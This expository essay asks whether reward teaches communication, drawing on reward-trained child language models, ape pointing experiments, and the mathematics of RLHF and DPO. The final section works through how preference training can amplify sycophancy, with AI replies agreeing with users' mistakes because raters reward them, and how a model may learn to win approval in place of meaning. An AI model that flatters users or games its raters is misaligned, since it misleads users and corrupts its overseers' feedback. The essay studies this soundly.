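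Gemini supplied both the reward and the measure of intelligibility, so the rising ratings show only that the child model learned to earn higher ratings from Gemini. The model may have become easier to understand, or it may have learned to produce whatever else Gemini rates highly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and argue that no better measure was available. They also had GPT-4 rate 125 of the utterances, and its ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.57. This suggests that Gemini's ratings were not arbitrary, but it doesn't show that GPT-4's ratings would also have risen over training. The model's growing likeness to children's speech is better evidence, because nobody rewarded it directly. The researchers take it as a sign that children learn through this kind of interaction, but the model could have come to sound like children while learning in a different way.

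Whether a listener can act on a message is a stricter test of being understood than a rating of clarity, which is still an opinion. In Zhu, Bisk and Neubig (2022), *Simulated Language Learning from Communicative Goals and Linguistic Input*, a speaker model described a photograph, and a listener model used the description to pick that photograph out from others. The speaker gained reward if the listener chose correctly and lost some if it chose wrongly or was too unsure to choose. Other speakers learned by imitating human-written captions, and some learned in both ways. When the photographs were hard to tell apart, listeners chose correctly 74 per cent of the time for speakers trained with the reward, whether or not they also imitated captions, and 59 per cent of the time for speakers that only imitated.

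But the speakers trained on reward alone became less fluent, apparently because they relied on fewer and fewer words. Speakers trained with the reward also stretched words to cover things that looked similar, as toddlers do. The results depended heavily on the listener. Changing one of its response thresholds by 0.05 could make the difference between the best result and failure.

Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) set up a similar text-only game in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*. The speaker summarised a passage, and the listener had to answer a question about the passage from the summary alone. The reward depended on how closely the answer matched the true one. A speaker could win this game by copying out the whole passage, so the researchers also tried penalising length. The speaker then dropped small words such as "the" and "of", as in a telegram. A different penalty, for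 text that the listener found hard to predict, prevented this. The researchers had found that ungrammatical messages made the listener's answers worse, so the reward carried some information about grammar, but neither version of the game improved the speaker's grammar.

### What reward adds to prediction

Reward seems to help most when a learner already knows some language. In *Modeling the Interaction Between Perception-Based and Production-Based Learning in Children's Early Acquisition*, Nikolaus and Fourtassi (2021) trained a network on cartoon scenes and their captions. As a stand-in for an adult's reaction, they rewarded the network's own descriptions for resembling human-written captions. The network then had to choose which of two sentences fitted a scene, so guessing would score 50 per cent. When reward followed a period of prediction, accuracy on verbs rose from 55 to 77 per cent,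 though accuracy on the people in the scenes fell from 87 to 79. When the two kinds of training alternated from the start, the network averaged 51 per cent across all the tests. Reward may have nothing useful to strengthen in a network that can't yet produce a sensible sentence.

In *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (Ma, Wang and Chai, 2024), alternating prediction and reward training from the start did no such damage. A "student" model took one step of reward training after every three steps of prediction. In each reward step, it continued sentences from their first five tokens (words or parts of words). A fully trained "teacher" model continued the same openings, and the student could learn from those versions too. Another model estimated how many training steps a student would normally need to write each continuation. The reward was the logarithm of the ratio of that estimate to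 the number of steps the student had taken so far. Text typical of step 5,000 therefore earned a positive reward at step 500 and a negative one at step 50,000.

The researchers measured how many steps the student took to get halfway from its worst to its best predictions of common words. On a collection of text chosen to resemble what children hear and read, prediction alone took about 870 steps. Adding rewards for the student's own attempts reduced this only to about 790, and on a collection of books it slightly slowed learning. Adding the teacher's versions without the student's attempts took about 400 steps, and adding both took about 130. All the students ended up with similar vocabularies. Seeing a better version evidently helped far more than getting a score, which fits the evidence that children use reformulations. However, the teacher only completed the same sentence and did not correct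 what the student had written.

### Being liked or being understood

*Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, 2026) compares the two rewards most directly. The researchers trained small models on up to 10 million words of caregivers' speech. They then used real conversations to train separate reward models to predict, from a child's words, how a caregiver would respond. One predicted warmth and approval, such as "that's amazing!" Others predicted acknowledgements such as "okay", requests for clarification (which counted against an utterance), replies close in meaning to the child's, and replies that reused the child's sentence pattern, as when "I eat" leads to "Mommy eats too".

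The table shows the estimated percentage-point change in the chance that a model's utterance was grammatical, compared with a model trained only to predict. The estimates account for utterance length.

| What the reward favoured | After 1 million words | After 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of the sentence pattern | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| No request for clarification | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledgement | +1.7 (not reliable) | +1.7 (not reliable) |
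| Warmth and approval | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Reply close in meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

Rewarding the models for being liked made their utterances less grammatical, while rewarding them for not confusing the caregiver made the utterances more grammatical. This fits Brown and Hanlon's observation that parents do not reward good grammar with approval. Approval did make the models' utterances longer, and Liu and colleagues suggest that warmth may encourage children to vocalise more. They also offer a reason for the poor result in the last row. Parents often reformulate faulty sentences while staying close to the original meaning, so the reward may have favoured the sentences that needed correcting.

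The largest gain came from reuse of the child's sentence pattern, which is at most an indirect sign of pleasure or understanding. Competent speakers may just be more likely to reuse a well-formed pattern. None of these rewards reliably improved the models' scores on standard tests, in which a model must give a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations* likewise found that, with clarification requests alone, models wrote more grammatical sentences but did no better on the tests. They may therefore have learned to avoid sentences they might get wrong rather than learned a new rule.

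This comparison has a deeper limitation as a test of being understood. The reward models received only the child's words, without the scene or the earlier conversation, and the models they trained had nothing in particular to communicate. A sentence could therefore earn reward for sounding clear, but not for conveying an intended meaning. The photograph and summary games test this better because the speaker had to convey something specific and the researchers knew what it was.

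Rewarding a model for highly rated replies worked no better than rewarding warmth in Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*. The researchers trained a model on conversations between children and caregivers, then tested whether it preferred a child's real reply to a random one. It did so 64.3 per cent of the time, but only 60.6 per cent after further training on another model's ratings of how fluent and fitting its replies were. Three other rewards, which compared its replies with another model's or used that model's confidence in them, also lowered the score. Training it directly to prefer real replies to random ones raised the score to 68.4 per cent, but this was the same task as the test. The researchers describe the work as a pilot and did not search for the best settings for each reward, so better-tuned rewards might lower the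 score less.

Training on human approval can also make a much larger model's grammar worse. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, one trained with RLHF and one without. They asked each to choose "is" or "are" after openings such as "The dog with the cats", where people often go wrong because "cats" is plural. On sentences of this type, the version without RLHF chose correctly 97 per cent of the time, and the RLHF version only 28 per cent. Across nine types of sentence, the RLHF version's pattern of success and failure closely matched people's, with a correlation of 0.86, while the other version's did not match at all. The researchers suggest that the model had already learned a tendency to make these errors from text, and that raters may have unwittingly favoured them. RLHF is probably the cause of the difference, but the two versions may have differed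 in other ways too.

In most of these experiments, reward changed how a learner used what it had already learned from prediction, and added little new knowledge. The improvement in verbs is an exception. Most of the models were far smaller than any chat model, but if the same holds for chat models, preference training affects whether a model uses its ability to work out what people mean more than whether it has that ability. Kwon's finding that base models already represent a sender's intent also suggests this.

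Being understood looks like a better reward than approval, because it depends on whether a particular message got through, while a listener can approve of a message that conveys nothing. It doesn't guarantee good language, as the telegrams and shrinking vocabularies show, and a speaker may learn to suit only one listener. It also rewards a child for getting her own meaning across, while a chat model mostly has to understand someone else's. The nearest equivalent for a chat model would be whether the user gets what they asked for or has to write back, "That's not what I meant."

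## What do great apes learn when people reward them for communicating?

Great apes in captivity often sign to people or point at things, and people often respond with food. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether these apes learn to tell people things or learn only which movements bring food, and about what kind of test could settle the question.

### Nim and his teachers

In the 1970s the psychologist Herbert Terrace tested whether a chimpanzee could learn to make sentences. Allen and Beatrice Gardner had already taught signs from American Sign Language to an infant chimpanzee called Washoe, and David Premack had taught another chimpanzee, Sarah, an artificial language of plastic symbols. Terrace named his chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky, after Noam Chomsky, who believed that only humans can learn grammar.

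Over three years, Terrace and his students and caregivers taught Nim to sign, either by moulding his hands or by making signs for him to copy. According to Columbia News' *Project Nim Revisited*, he learned 128 signs and used them to get food, drink, hugs and other physical rewards. In Skinner's terms, the signs were mands. Nim sometimes signed "hug" after he had bitten someone too hard or touched something forbidden. Terrace and Bever, in *Language in the Chimpanzee*, thought he was asking for reassurance rather than describing an emotion.

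Nim also combined signs. Terrace, Petitto and colleagues analysed more than 19,000 of his combinations in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979). In two-sign combinations, some signs, such as "more", tended to come in a particular position. Neither memorised phrases nor a simple habit of putting certain signs first could explain the pattern, so it looked like the beginnings of grammar.

Terrace changed his mind while preparing the findings for publication. He was watching a video he had already seen at least a dozen times when he noticed that the teachers were making the same signs as Nim about a quarter of a second earlier. In Scientific American's *Project Nim the Untold Story*, he explains that he had missed this because he had always watched Nim's hands. Further analysis of the tapes showed that most of Nim's utterances followed a prompt from his teacher, as *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*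 also reports. Nim also interrupted his teachers far more than a child interrupts adults. According to Columbia Magazine, Terrace then watched films of Washoe and the gorilla Koko, and saw people inadvertently prompting them too. This evidence is weaker because he was working from other people's films.

The prompting makes Nim's signs poor evidence that he understood anything, though it doesn't prove that he lacked understanding, since children copy adults too. His teachers wanted him to converse, but they rewarded him for making a suitable sign, and copying them was an easy way to make one. Nobody planned this or noticed it at the time.

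In *Why Chimpanzees Can't Learn Language*, Terrace later offered a broader explanation for Nim's failure. He argues that chimpanzees can learn to demand rewards but not to name things, and that infants who only made demands would never learn language either. He traces naming to two relationships that infants have with their parents before they say their first words, the exchange of feelings (intersubjectivity) and joint attention. On this view, Nim never learned words because he never shared an interest in something with another individual for its own sake.

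Project Nim alone cannot confirm this. If signing a request earns food or a hug, an ape has little reason to sign for any other purpose. Nim might therefore have signed only to get things, even if he was able to name them.

### Kanzi

A bonobo called Kanzi learned symbols largely without such drilling. He grew up among people who used lexigrams, abstract symbols that each stand for a word or idea. The psychologist Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues used them to communicate with bonobos. According to *Animals as Communication Partners* (2026), Kanzi learned lexigrams by observation, without formal instruction, and went on to combine several at a time.

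Kanzi also came to understand some spoken English. In 1993 Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues compared his responses to spoken requests with those of a two-year-old child. *Are Chimpanzees Really So Poor at Understanding Imperative Pointing?* (Hopkins, Russell and colleagues, 2013) reports that Kanzi understood many of the requests better than the child did. He understood requests such as "Put the telephone on the TV" and "Put the mushrooms in the cabinet", and he put the soap in the refrigerator when asked.

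These requests are more informative because they are odd: Kanzi probably hadn't learned to put soap in the refrigerator as part of a routine. They are a weaker test of grammar, because someone who recognised only the words "soap" and "refrigerator" would probably do the same thing. They also don't show why Kanzi complied. He may have worked out what the speaker wanted, or learned over many years that people are pleased when he does what their words describe.

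Still, Kanzi's performance is evidence against a general claim that apes can't learn words. Terrace's claim was about chimpanzees. Kanzi was a bonobo, and his upbringing and teachers also differed from Nim's, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of drilling.

### Following a pointing finger

Few apes grow up as Kanzi did, so most researchers have studied a simpler kind of communication. In the object-choice task, a person hides food in one of two or more containers while the ape can't see, and then points to the right one. The ape chooses a container and gets any food inside. Human infants can use the pointing to find what's hidden by 12 to 14 months. Apes have often chosen at random, although they readily follow a person's gaze.

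One explanation is that understanding pointing takes two steps. The ape must realise that the person wants it to attend to the container, and then work out why. The container is not interesting in itself, so pointing to it helps only an ape that assumes the person is trying to help. Apes rarely tell one another where to find food, so they may not make that assumption.

If this is the difficulty, chimpanzees should do better when the person who points wants something for herself. *Dogs (Canis familiaris), but Not Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), Understand Imperative Pointing* (Kirchhofer, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2012) tested this with 20 chimpanzees. Two everyday objects, such as a rope and a hose, lay behind the chimpanzee, out of the experimenter's reach. She pointed at one, looked back and forth between it and the chimpanzee, and said "Give it to me!" The chimpanzee got a reward for handing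 over that object and nothing for choosing the other.

The chimpanzees handed over an object in about 96 per cent of trials, so they understood the exchange. But they chose the right object in only 8.15 of 16 trials on average, when guessing would give eight. Thirty-two pet dogs averaged 11.16. On the first trial, before the rewards could have taught the animals anything, 24 of the 32 dogs chose correctly but only nine of the 20 chimpanzees did. Kirchhofer and colleagues concluded that understanding someone's intentions is different from understanding their communicative intentions. They also allowed that the chimpanzees may have understood which object the experimenter meant but thought it irrelevant to getting food.

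In *Bonobos and chimpanzees exploit helpful but not prohibitive gestures*, MacLean and Hare (2015) tested 20 chimpanzees and 20 bonobos at African sanctuaries, recording where the apes looked as well as what they chose. The experimenter put a piece of banana on each side of a table and pointed to one. For half of the apes he was a helper, and they could eat the piece he pointed to. For the others he was a competitor, who pulled the table away if they chose that piece but let them eat the other one. Before each session, he showed the apes which role he had by sharing a piece of banana or snatching it away.

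This is a conflict case, because an ape that follows the hand and an ape that understands what the competitor means by pointing would choose different pieces. MacLean and Hare repeated the experiment with less conspicuous gestures, using 31 or 32 of the apes. The table shows how often the apes chose the piece the competitor pointed to.

| Gesture | Helper's point ("take this") | Competitor's point ("not this") |
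|---|---|---|
| Hand about 5 cm from the food | 69% | 58% |
| Finger about 25 cm from the food | 57% | 54% |
| Finger held at the chest | 49% | 53% |

If the apes had understood the competitor's point, they would have scored well below 50 per cent in the last column, but they never scored that low. They seem to have been drawn to whatever the hand was near, and to have chosen at random when it was not near anything.

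With the closest gesture, MacLean and Hare could reliably tell where 19 of the apes looked. These apes looked first at the food the experimenter had pointed to about nine times in ten, whether he was helping or competing. When he used the same gesture to help all the apes find food hidden in one of two bowls, they chose the right bowl 73 per cent of the time, although those 19 looked at it first 89 per cent of the time. MacLean and Hare took this as some support for the view that apes follow a gesture's direction more readily than they understand the intention behind it.

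But the competitor's version also demands self-control, since the ape has to turn away from a piece of banana just after a hand has drawn attention to it. An ape could understand the gesture and still reach for the wrong piece. The apes improved with practice. With the closest gesture, their choices of the forbidden piece fell from 64 per cent in the first session to 52 per cent in the second, mostly because the chimpanzees improved. That looks more like gradual learning from reward than a sudden understanding of what the experimenter meant.

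### Rearing and test conditions

David Leavens, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, and his colleagues argue that apes' poor results in the object-choice task reflect how they live and how researchers test them. In *Ontogeny vs. phylogeny in primate/canid comparisons* (2019), Clark, Elsherif and Leavens compiled data on 2,064 dogs and 470 apes and monkeys from 71 studies. They classified 91 per cent of the dogs as having close daily contact with people, compared with 6 per cent of the primates. Researchers tested 99 per cent of the primates, but fewer than 1 per cent of the dogs, from behind a barrier, usually a cage. The containers were also typically much closer together for primates, which may make it easier for them to stare at the containers and ignore the person.

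These differences can affect the results. Dogs raised in kennels with little human contact follow points less well than pets do. Kirchhofer and colleagues' dogs averaged 12.18 correct choices in 16 trials without a barrier but only 10.13 with one. Those dogs may also not have been typical of their species. Hopkins and colleagues point out that 27 of the 32 came from working breeds, including many retrievers, and that 41 of the 73 dogs recruited dropped out, mostly because they wouldn't fetch.

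However, not all the differences put primates at a disadvantage. Researchers usually pointed from close to the container when testing primates and from further away when testing dogs. They also usually held the point until a primate chose, which ought to have made it easier to follow. There is also little direct evidence that rearing affects how well apes do on the task. Clark and colleagues had too few primates with close human contact for a proper comparison. Hopkins, Mulholland and colleagues tested 138 chimpanzees and found no effect of rearing (*Neuroanatomical correlates of individual differences in the object choice task in chimpanzees*, 2022).

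In a 2013 study, Hopkins and colleagues gave 35 captive chimpanzees a task based on exchanging objects for food, which many of them were already used to doing. An experimenter asked each chimpanzee to drop a small rock into whichever of two pipes she pointed to. They chose correctly 66 per cent of the time in the first session of 20 trials, and 30 of them eventually reached 80 per cent. When the researchers added a third pipe, those 30 chose correctly 71 per cent of the time in the first session, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

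This shows that chimpanzees can learn to follow a person's pointing, even in a slightly different arrangement. It is weaker evidence that they understand the pointing as a request. The experimenter held her finger within about ten centimetres of the pipe, and every correct choice earned a click and some food. The chimpanzees had also practised with a single pipe, and nobody recorded for how long. They may have learned only that they get food when they put the rock where the finger is.

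Two reports from 2026 make it harder to maintain that apes cannot follow points. One is a conference abstract, *Captive great apes follow human pointing gestures*, in which Allritz, Bohn and colleagues tested 39 apes from four species. They based five gestures on how apes and their keepers really interact and gave the apes 240 trials, far more than most earlier researchers had. The apes followed the points. Some gestures included more movement towards the target or more signs that the person was trying to communicate, but even the fullest versions improved performance only marginally. The researchers concluded that apes have a limited understanding of what a point refers to or why the person is making it.

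The results fit that conclusion but do not establish it. Apes that could already follow the plain gestures may have had little use for the extra signs. The researchers also found that apes that did well with one gesture tended to do well with the others, so some of the 39 may have understood more than the average suggests.

Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged*, found that chimpanzees followed pointing more often when the experimenter added other signals. They gave nine chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary a key that would open only one of two boxes, one of which held tools they needed to get some grapes. An experimenter pointed at that box with her arm across her body, so that her hand was not much closer to one box than the other. The chimpanzees chose correctly 73 per cent of the time when she also called them by name and imitated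 the grunts that chimpanzees make over food, and 53 per cent of the time when she pointed silently. When she grunted and looked at the right box but neither pointed nor called, they chose correctly 46 per cent of the time.

Melis and colleagues argue that chimpanzees searching for food pay little attention to people, but understand a helpful pointing gesture once something makes them attend to it. Four of their nine chimpanzees had been among Kirchhofer and colleagues' subjects, none of whom had done better than chance. One of the four, Indi, now chose correctly 11 times out of 12 even when the experimenter pointed silently. This result weakens the case that the earlier failures showed a lack of understanding.

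The experiment by Melis and colleagues does not show that the chimpanzees recognised an intention to help. Calling a chimpanzee's name may make it look up, and after that it may need only a learned link between an outstretched arm and food. Accuracy did not rise over the trials, so the chimpanzees probably didn't learn that link during the experiment, but they had lived among people for years and may have learned it earlier. Melis and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't say whether the name or the grunts made the difference. Overall, the evidence now favours the view that many apes can follow a human point under good conditions, but whether they take the gesture as an attempt to tell them something remains unsettled.

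### Pointing for a partner who does not know

Apes also point for people. According to the University of Sussex's *Chimpanzees*, which describes Leavens's research, between 50 and 60 per cent of chimpanzees in institutions point, but wild chimpanzees very rarely do. Captive chimpanzees do not point at food they can't reach when nobody is there to see.

Apes could have learned to point entirely through reward, if keepers gave them fruit they had tried and failed to reach through the mesh. A better test is whether apes point more for a person who doesn't know where the food is than for one who does.

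Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested three male bonobos, including Kanzi, then 43. Each bonobo sat across a table from a human partner, with three upturned cups between them. A second person hid food under one cup while the bonobo watched. In the familiarisation trials, the partner watched too and then uncovered the food, and the bonobo received it without having to point.

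In the test trials, a barrier stood between the partner and the cups while the second person hid the food. In some trials, the barrier had a window that let the partner see which cup held the food. After the second person removed the barrier, the partner spent ten seconds looking over the cups and asking where the food was. He did this whether or not he knew, so the bonobos could not tell from his behaviour at that stage what he knew. Each bonobo had 24 trials with a knowledgeable partner and 24 with an ignorant one.

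The odds that a bonobo pointed were roughly three and a half times as high when the partner was ignorant. The bonobos also pointed sooner, and usually at the right cup. In a further test, one of them, Nyota, pointed more for an ignorant partner than when there was no partner, so he was not merely reaching for the food. Townrow and Krupenye concluded that bonobos can represent another individual's ignorance in some form and communicate accordingly.

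Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, replied that the bonobos could have done this by repeating what had got them food before. During familiarisation, they had learned that they didn't need to point when the partner had watched somebody hide the food. The trials with a window were almost the same, so the bonobos may simply have continued not to point. When the partner hadn't seen the food being hidden and the bonobo didn't point, he had to guess among three cups, and the bonobo got the food only about a third of the time. Pointing therefore improved a bonobo's chances of getting food in exactly those trials. The bonobos may also have learned long before the experiment that pointing gets food from people, and stopped only where familiarisation had taught them it was unnecessary.

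Townrow and Krupenye reported no evidence that the bonobos learned during the experiment. This makes it less likely that they discovered during the test trials that pointing brings a reward after an opaque barrier, though a gradual change would be hard to detect in so few trials. It doesn't rule out habits formed during familiarisation or earlier in life. *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents* (2025) notes that the bonobos at this centre regularly take part in cognitive tests.

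Both kinds of test trial introduced a barrier that the bonobos had not met in familiarisation, so Tauzin's explanation works only if they treated the barrier with a window as more like what they knew. They could have done that because they understood that the partner could see the food, or because they had learned a simpler rule, that there is no need to point if the partner is facing the cups in plain view while someone hides the food. Townrow and Krupenye themselves say that their design isolates the partner's attention as the cue, and that bonobos might use it for "mindreading (or behavior-reading)".

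Townrow and Krupenye do not appear to have published an answer to Tauzin, but they did answer a different objection, which Royka and Santos raised in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance* (2025). Royka and Santos imagine a prisoner chained in a dungeon who sees a stranger pass the window, near the key. The prisoner has no idea what the stranger knows, but would still bang on the window and point. Similarly, a bonobo might point because it has no expectation about what its partner will do, rather than because it thinks he doesn't know. In *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025), Townrow and Krupenye say their own reading fits the wider research better, but concede that their experiment cannot completely rule out this alternative. Krupenye also told Scientific American that it was unclear whether bonobos are aware of changing what someone thinks.

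### Why the test has to be new

Tauzin's letter draws on an argument the philosopher Daniel Dennett made in 1978, in a debate about whether chimpanzees understand minds. Dennett held that a test of this must use a task that is new to the animal, because in a familiar one it can rely on whatever has worked before. The same reasoning applies to any learner with a history of rewards. Its success in situations like those where it was rewarded doesn't show whether it understands someone's mind or has only learned how to get a reward.

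In *Context-sensitive adjustment of pointing in great apes*, Tauzin, Bohn and colleagues (2020) had tried to meet this requirement by making the apes' usual way of pointing misleading. About 20 apes took part in each of three experiments and could ask for either a grape or a slice of carrot, which they liked less. In the first experiment, the apes could point through a hole in a clear panel. To indicate food that wasn't in front of the hole, they often had to bend a finger or point from behind the panel instead. They did this in 39 per cent of the trials that required it when the food was the grape and 5 per cent when it was the carrot. They could evidently change how they pointed in order to get what they wanted.

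In the second experiment, one plate stood behind the other. When the carrot was in front and the grape behind, pointing straight ahead could seem to mean the carrot, so pointing from the side would be clearer. Apes pointed from the side in 18 per cent of these trials, and in 9 per cent when the grape was in front. But they also did so in 20 per cent of trials where the grape was at the back and the front plate was empty, where pointing straight ahead was unambiguous. They seem to have adjusted to the distance of the grape rather than to how a person would interpret the gesture. However, they may have remembered the carrot from the front plate in earlier trials and wanted to avoid it.

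The third experiment varied what the person knew. One experimenter hid the grape and the carrot under two cups, one behind the other, and left the room. Then either she or a colleague who hadn't seen her hide them came in to receive the ape's request. The apes pointed from the side in 13 per cent of trials when the grape was at the back and 4 per cent when it was at the front. Whether the person knew the grape's location made no reliable difference. Tauzin reports that human infants in a later study did adapt their pointing to help someone who was ignorant or mistaken.

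These results count against a general ability to adjust pointing to what someone knows, but they don't show that apes can't tell who knows what. An ape may keep track of what a person has seen but not be able to use this to choose a better gesture. The apes also pointed from the side so rarely that a small difference between the two people would have been hard to find. Past rewards could also have hidden an ability, because these apes had taken part in studies where researchers asked them to point through the hole nearest to the food they wanted. So although success on a new test is more convincing, failure doesn't establish that apes lack the ability.

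The two tasks also required different decisions. Kanzi and the other bonobos only had to decide whether to point, while the apes in the third experiment had to decide how to point so that a particular person would understand. Apes may well be able to decide whether to point without being able to work out how. Reward could also teach them whether to point more easily, because they would only need to learn when a familiar gesture is rewarded.

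Novelty is also a matter of degree. The barrier was new to the bonobos, but they had already gotten food by pointing. Kirchhofer and colleagues' dogs could not have learned from the experiment before their first trial, but most pet dogs have seen people point at home. Kanzi's request about the soap was for an unfamiliar action, but it used words he knew.

Another option is to study communication that people have not rewarded. In 2012, Catherine Crockford and her colleagues found that wild chimpanzees gave more alarm calls about a snake when their companions didn't know it was there. No experimenter had trained them, but they may have been reacting to their companions' behaviour or to their own alarm. Royka and Santos suggest a test in which an ape would not have to communicate. It would watch a person go straight to the right place out of 50 without having seen where the food was. The ape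 might be surprised if it understood that the person didn't know where the food was, but it would have no reason to be if it simply had no expectation about the person.

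## What does preference training reward?

Developers of chat models record the raters' choices, and two short formulas describe the standard way of turning those choices into behaviour. Developers therefore have more evidence about what was learned than psychologists do when a keeper gives a chimpanzee fruit for pointing. The keeper doesn't record what exactly earned the fruit, so psychologists have to guess what the animal has learned. The formulas show how hard training pushes a model towards the replies that raters prefer, but not whether the model produces those replies by working out what people mean or by predicting what raters will like.

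### From choices to rewards

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every reply has a score, and that the bigger the gap between two replies' scores, the more often raters choose the higher-scoring one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it in this form, with slightly different symbols:

P(A over B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

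Here x is the user's message, and A and B are two replies to it. P(A over B | x) is the probability that a rater who sees both replies prefers A. The reward r(x, A) is a number for how much raters like A as a reply to x, and r(x, B) is the same for B. exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets.

How often raters choose one reply over another depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If reply A's reward is 0.405 higher than reply B's, raters choose A 60 per cent of the time, because exp(0.405) is about 1.5, and 1.5 / (1.5 + 1) is 0.6. Adding ten to both rewards would not change this percentage, so a reward is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other replies to the same message.

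Nobody can observe r directly, so developers estimate it by adjusting the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. A writer's intent therefore affects the reward only through its effect on those choices.

The formula also treats disagreement as noise around one shared score. Suppose 100 people send the message about the short story, "I finally finished it. Here it is", and each rates the replies. Sixty want praise and 40 want criticism. The reward model receives the same words every time, so it learns the same scores as if all 100 had leaned slightly towards praise. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite earlier projects in which raters agreed with one another only 68 to 72 per cent of the time, and with the researchers 63 to 77 per cent. They therefore doubt that there is one true reward to find.

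### From rewards to replies

The developer next trains the chat model to earn high rewards, but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which has usually already learned to imitate good answers. Korbak and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the best strategy would be to always give the single highest-scoring reply, even if the rewards captured people's preferences perfectly. Rafailov and colleagues add that the reward model is accurate only for replies like those it learned from, so a chat model that strays too far may receive unreliable scores.

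The penalty is a number β multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The average reward minus this penalty is highest when the chat model's probabilities are:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In this formula, π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives reply y to message x, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives it. As before, r(x, y) is the reward. The developer chooses β > 0, which sets the strength of the penalty. Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. A reply's new probability is thus proportional to its old probability times exp(r(x, y) / β).

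Suppose only two replies to the short story are possible. The starting model gives a candid reply 70 per cent of the time and a flattering one 30 per cent. Raters prefer the flattering reply 60 to 40, so its reward is higher by ln(1.5), or about 0.405. Set the candid reply's reward at zero and β at 0.1. For the flattering reply, exp(reward/β) is 1.5 to the power of ten, or about 57.7. Multiplying this by the starting probability of 0.3 gives 17.3. For the candid reply, exp(0) is 1, which leaves 0.7. Z(x) is the sum, 18.0. The trained model therefore gives the flattering reply 17.3/18.0, or about 96 per cent, of the time, although only 60 per cent of raters preferred it.

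If the raters instead prefer replies without flattery by the same amount, then by the same calculation, training almost eliminates flattery. The table gives the share of flattering replies after training, starting from 30 per cent in every case.

| Raters who prefer the flattering reply | Weak push (β = 1) | Strong push (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 96% |
| 52% | 32% | 49% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
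| 48% | 28% | 16% |
| 40% | 22% | 0.7% |

So the method amplifies whatever preference the raters have and has no built-in bias towards flattery. When β is small, a preference that a developer might never notice can change behaviour a lot. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, with the starting model as the prior belief and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. On that reading, setting β to 0.1 treats a three-to-two preference for flattery as ten independent pieces of evidence, each favouring flattery three to two.

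Developers can also train the chat model directly on raters' choices, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived a way to do this, direct preference optimization (DPO), by rearranging the second formula. In theory, DPO has the same optimum as training with a reward model, so a bias among raters should have the same effect. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the two methods are equivalent only under an assumption that usually goes unstated.

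Real models can choose from far more than two replies, so training can favour candour even when flattery wins most comparisons. Suppose that one candid reply in ten is so helpful that raters prefer it to flattery 99 times in 100, but they prefer flattery to the other nine by 60 to 40. Flattery would win about 54 per cent of comparisons overall. But with β at 0.1, the trained model would give the excellent candid replies almost every time, because the formula gives the highest rewards so much weight. Whether training teaches flattery therefore depends partly on how good the best candid replies are.

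In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) apply the same mathematics to replies that agree with a user's false belief and replies that correct it. They prove that a weak push makes agreement more common if the agreeing replies have the higher average reward, and less common if the correcting replies do. When the push is strong, a few replies with extreme rewards can reverse this effect. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so a large value means a strong push.)

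They also point out that training hardly shifts a model that is already confident of the right answer, but the model has to be very confident. In the example with two replies and β at 0.1, a starting model that flattered 1 per cent of the time would still end up flattering 37 per cent of the time.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a wrong answer that the user half believes. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. The corrections generally scored higher on the rest, so these reward models had not simply learned that agreement is good.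 When the researchers had a chat model write several replies and kept only the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on the first group of prompts and rarer on the others. These results do not measure how much finished chat models flatter people, since developers do more than maximise one reward.

### Two rules that fit the same choices

Even if raters are conscientious, a model could learn either of two rules from their choices. The intent rule is to prefer the reply that serves what the person meant, and the approval rule is to prefer the reply that the rater will choose. If raters always choose the reply that serves the person's intent, both rules predict every choice correctly, and more choices of the same kind can't distinguish them, as in Quine's puzzle about the rabbit.

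Raters' mistakes favor learning what earns approval over learning what people mean. The training data record what raters chose, so when a rater misjudges what someone meant, only the rule based on approval can predict that choice.

The AI researcher Charlie Steiner ran into this problem when he tried to treat reference as a game. In the game, described in *How to get value learning and reference wrong* (Steiner, 2019), a person presents some objects as examples, and a machine has to find the category the person has in mind. People are good at this partly because they share concepts. With a few gestures and some broken Latin, you could get an ancient Roman to sort horses from other things, even though horses are very complicated. Potassium-40 is physically much simpler, but a Roman would need a long course of instruction to recognise it. Steiner wanted a machine with the same bias, so that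 it would try concepts obvious to humans before alien ones.

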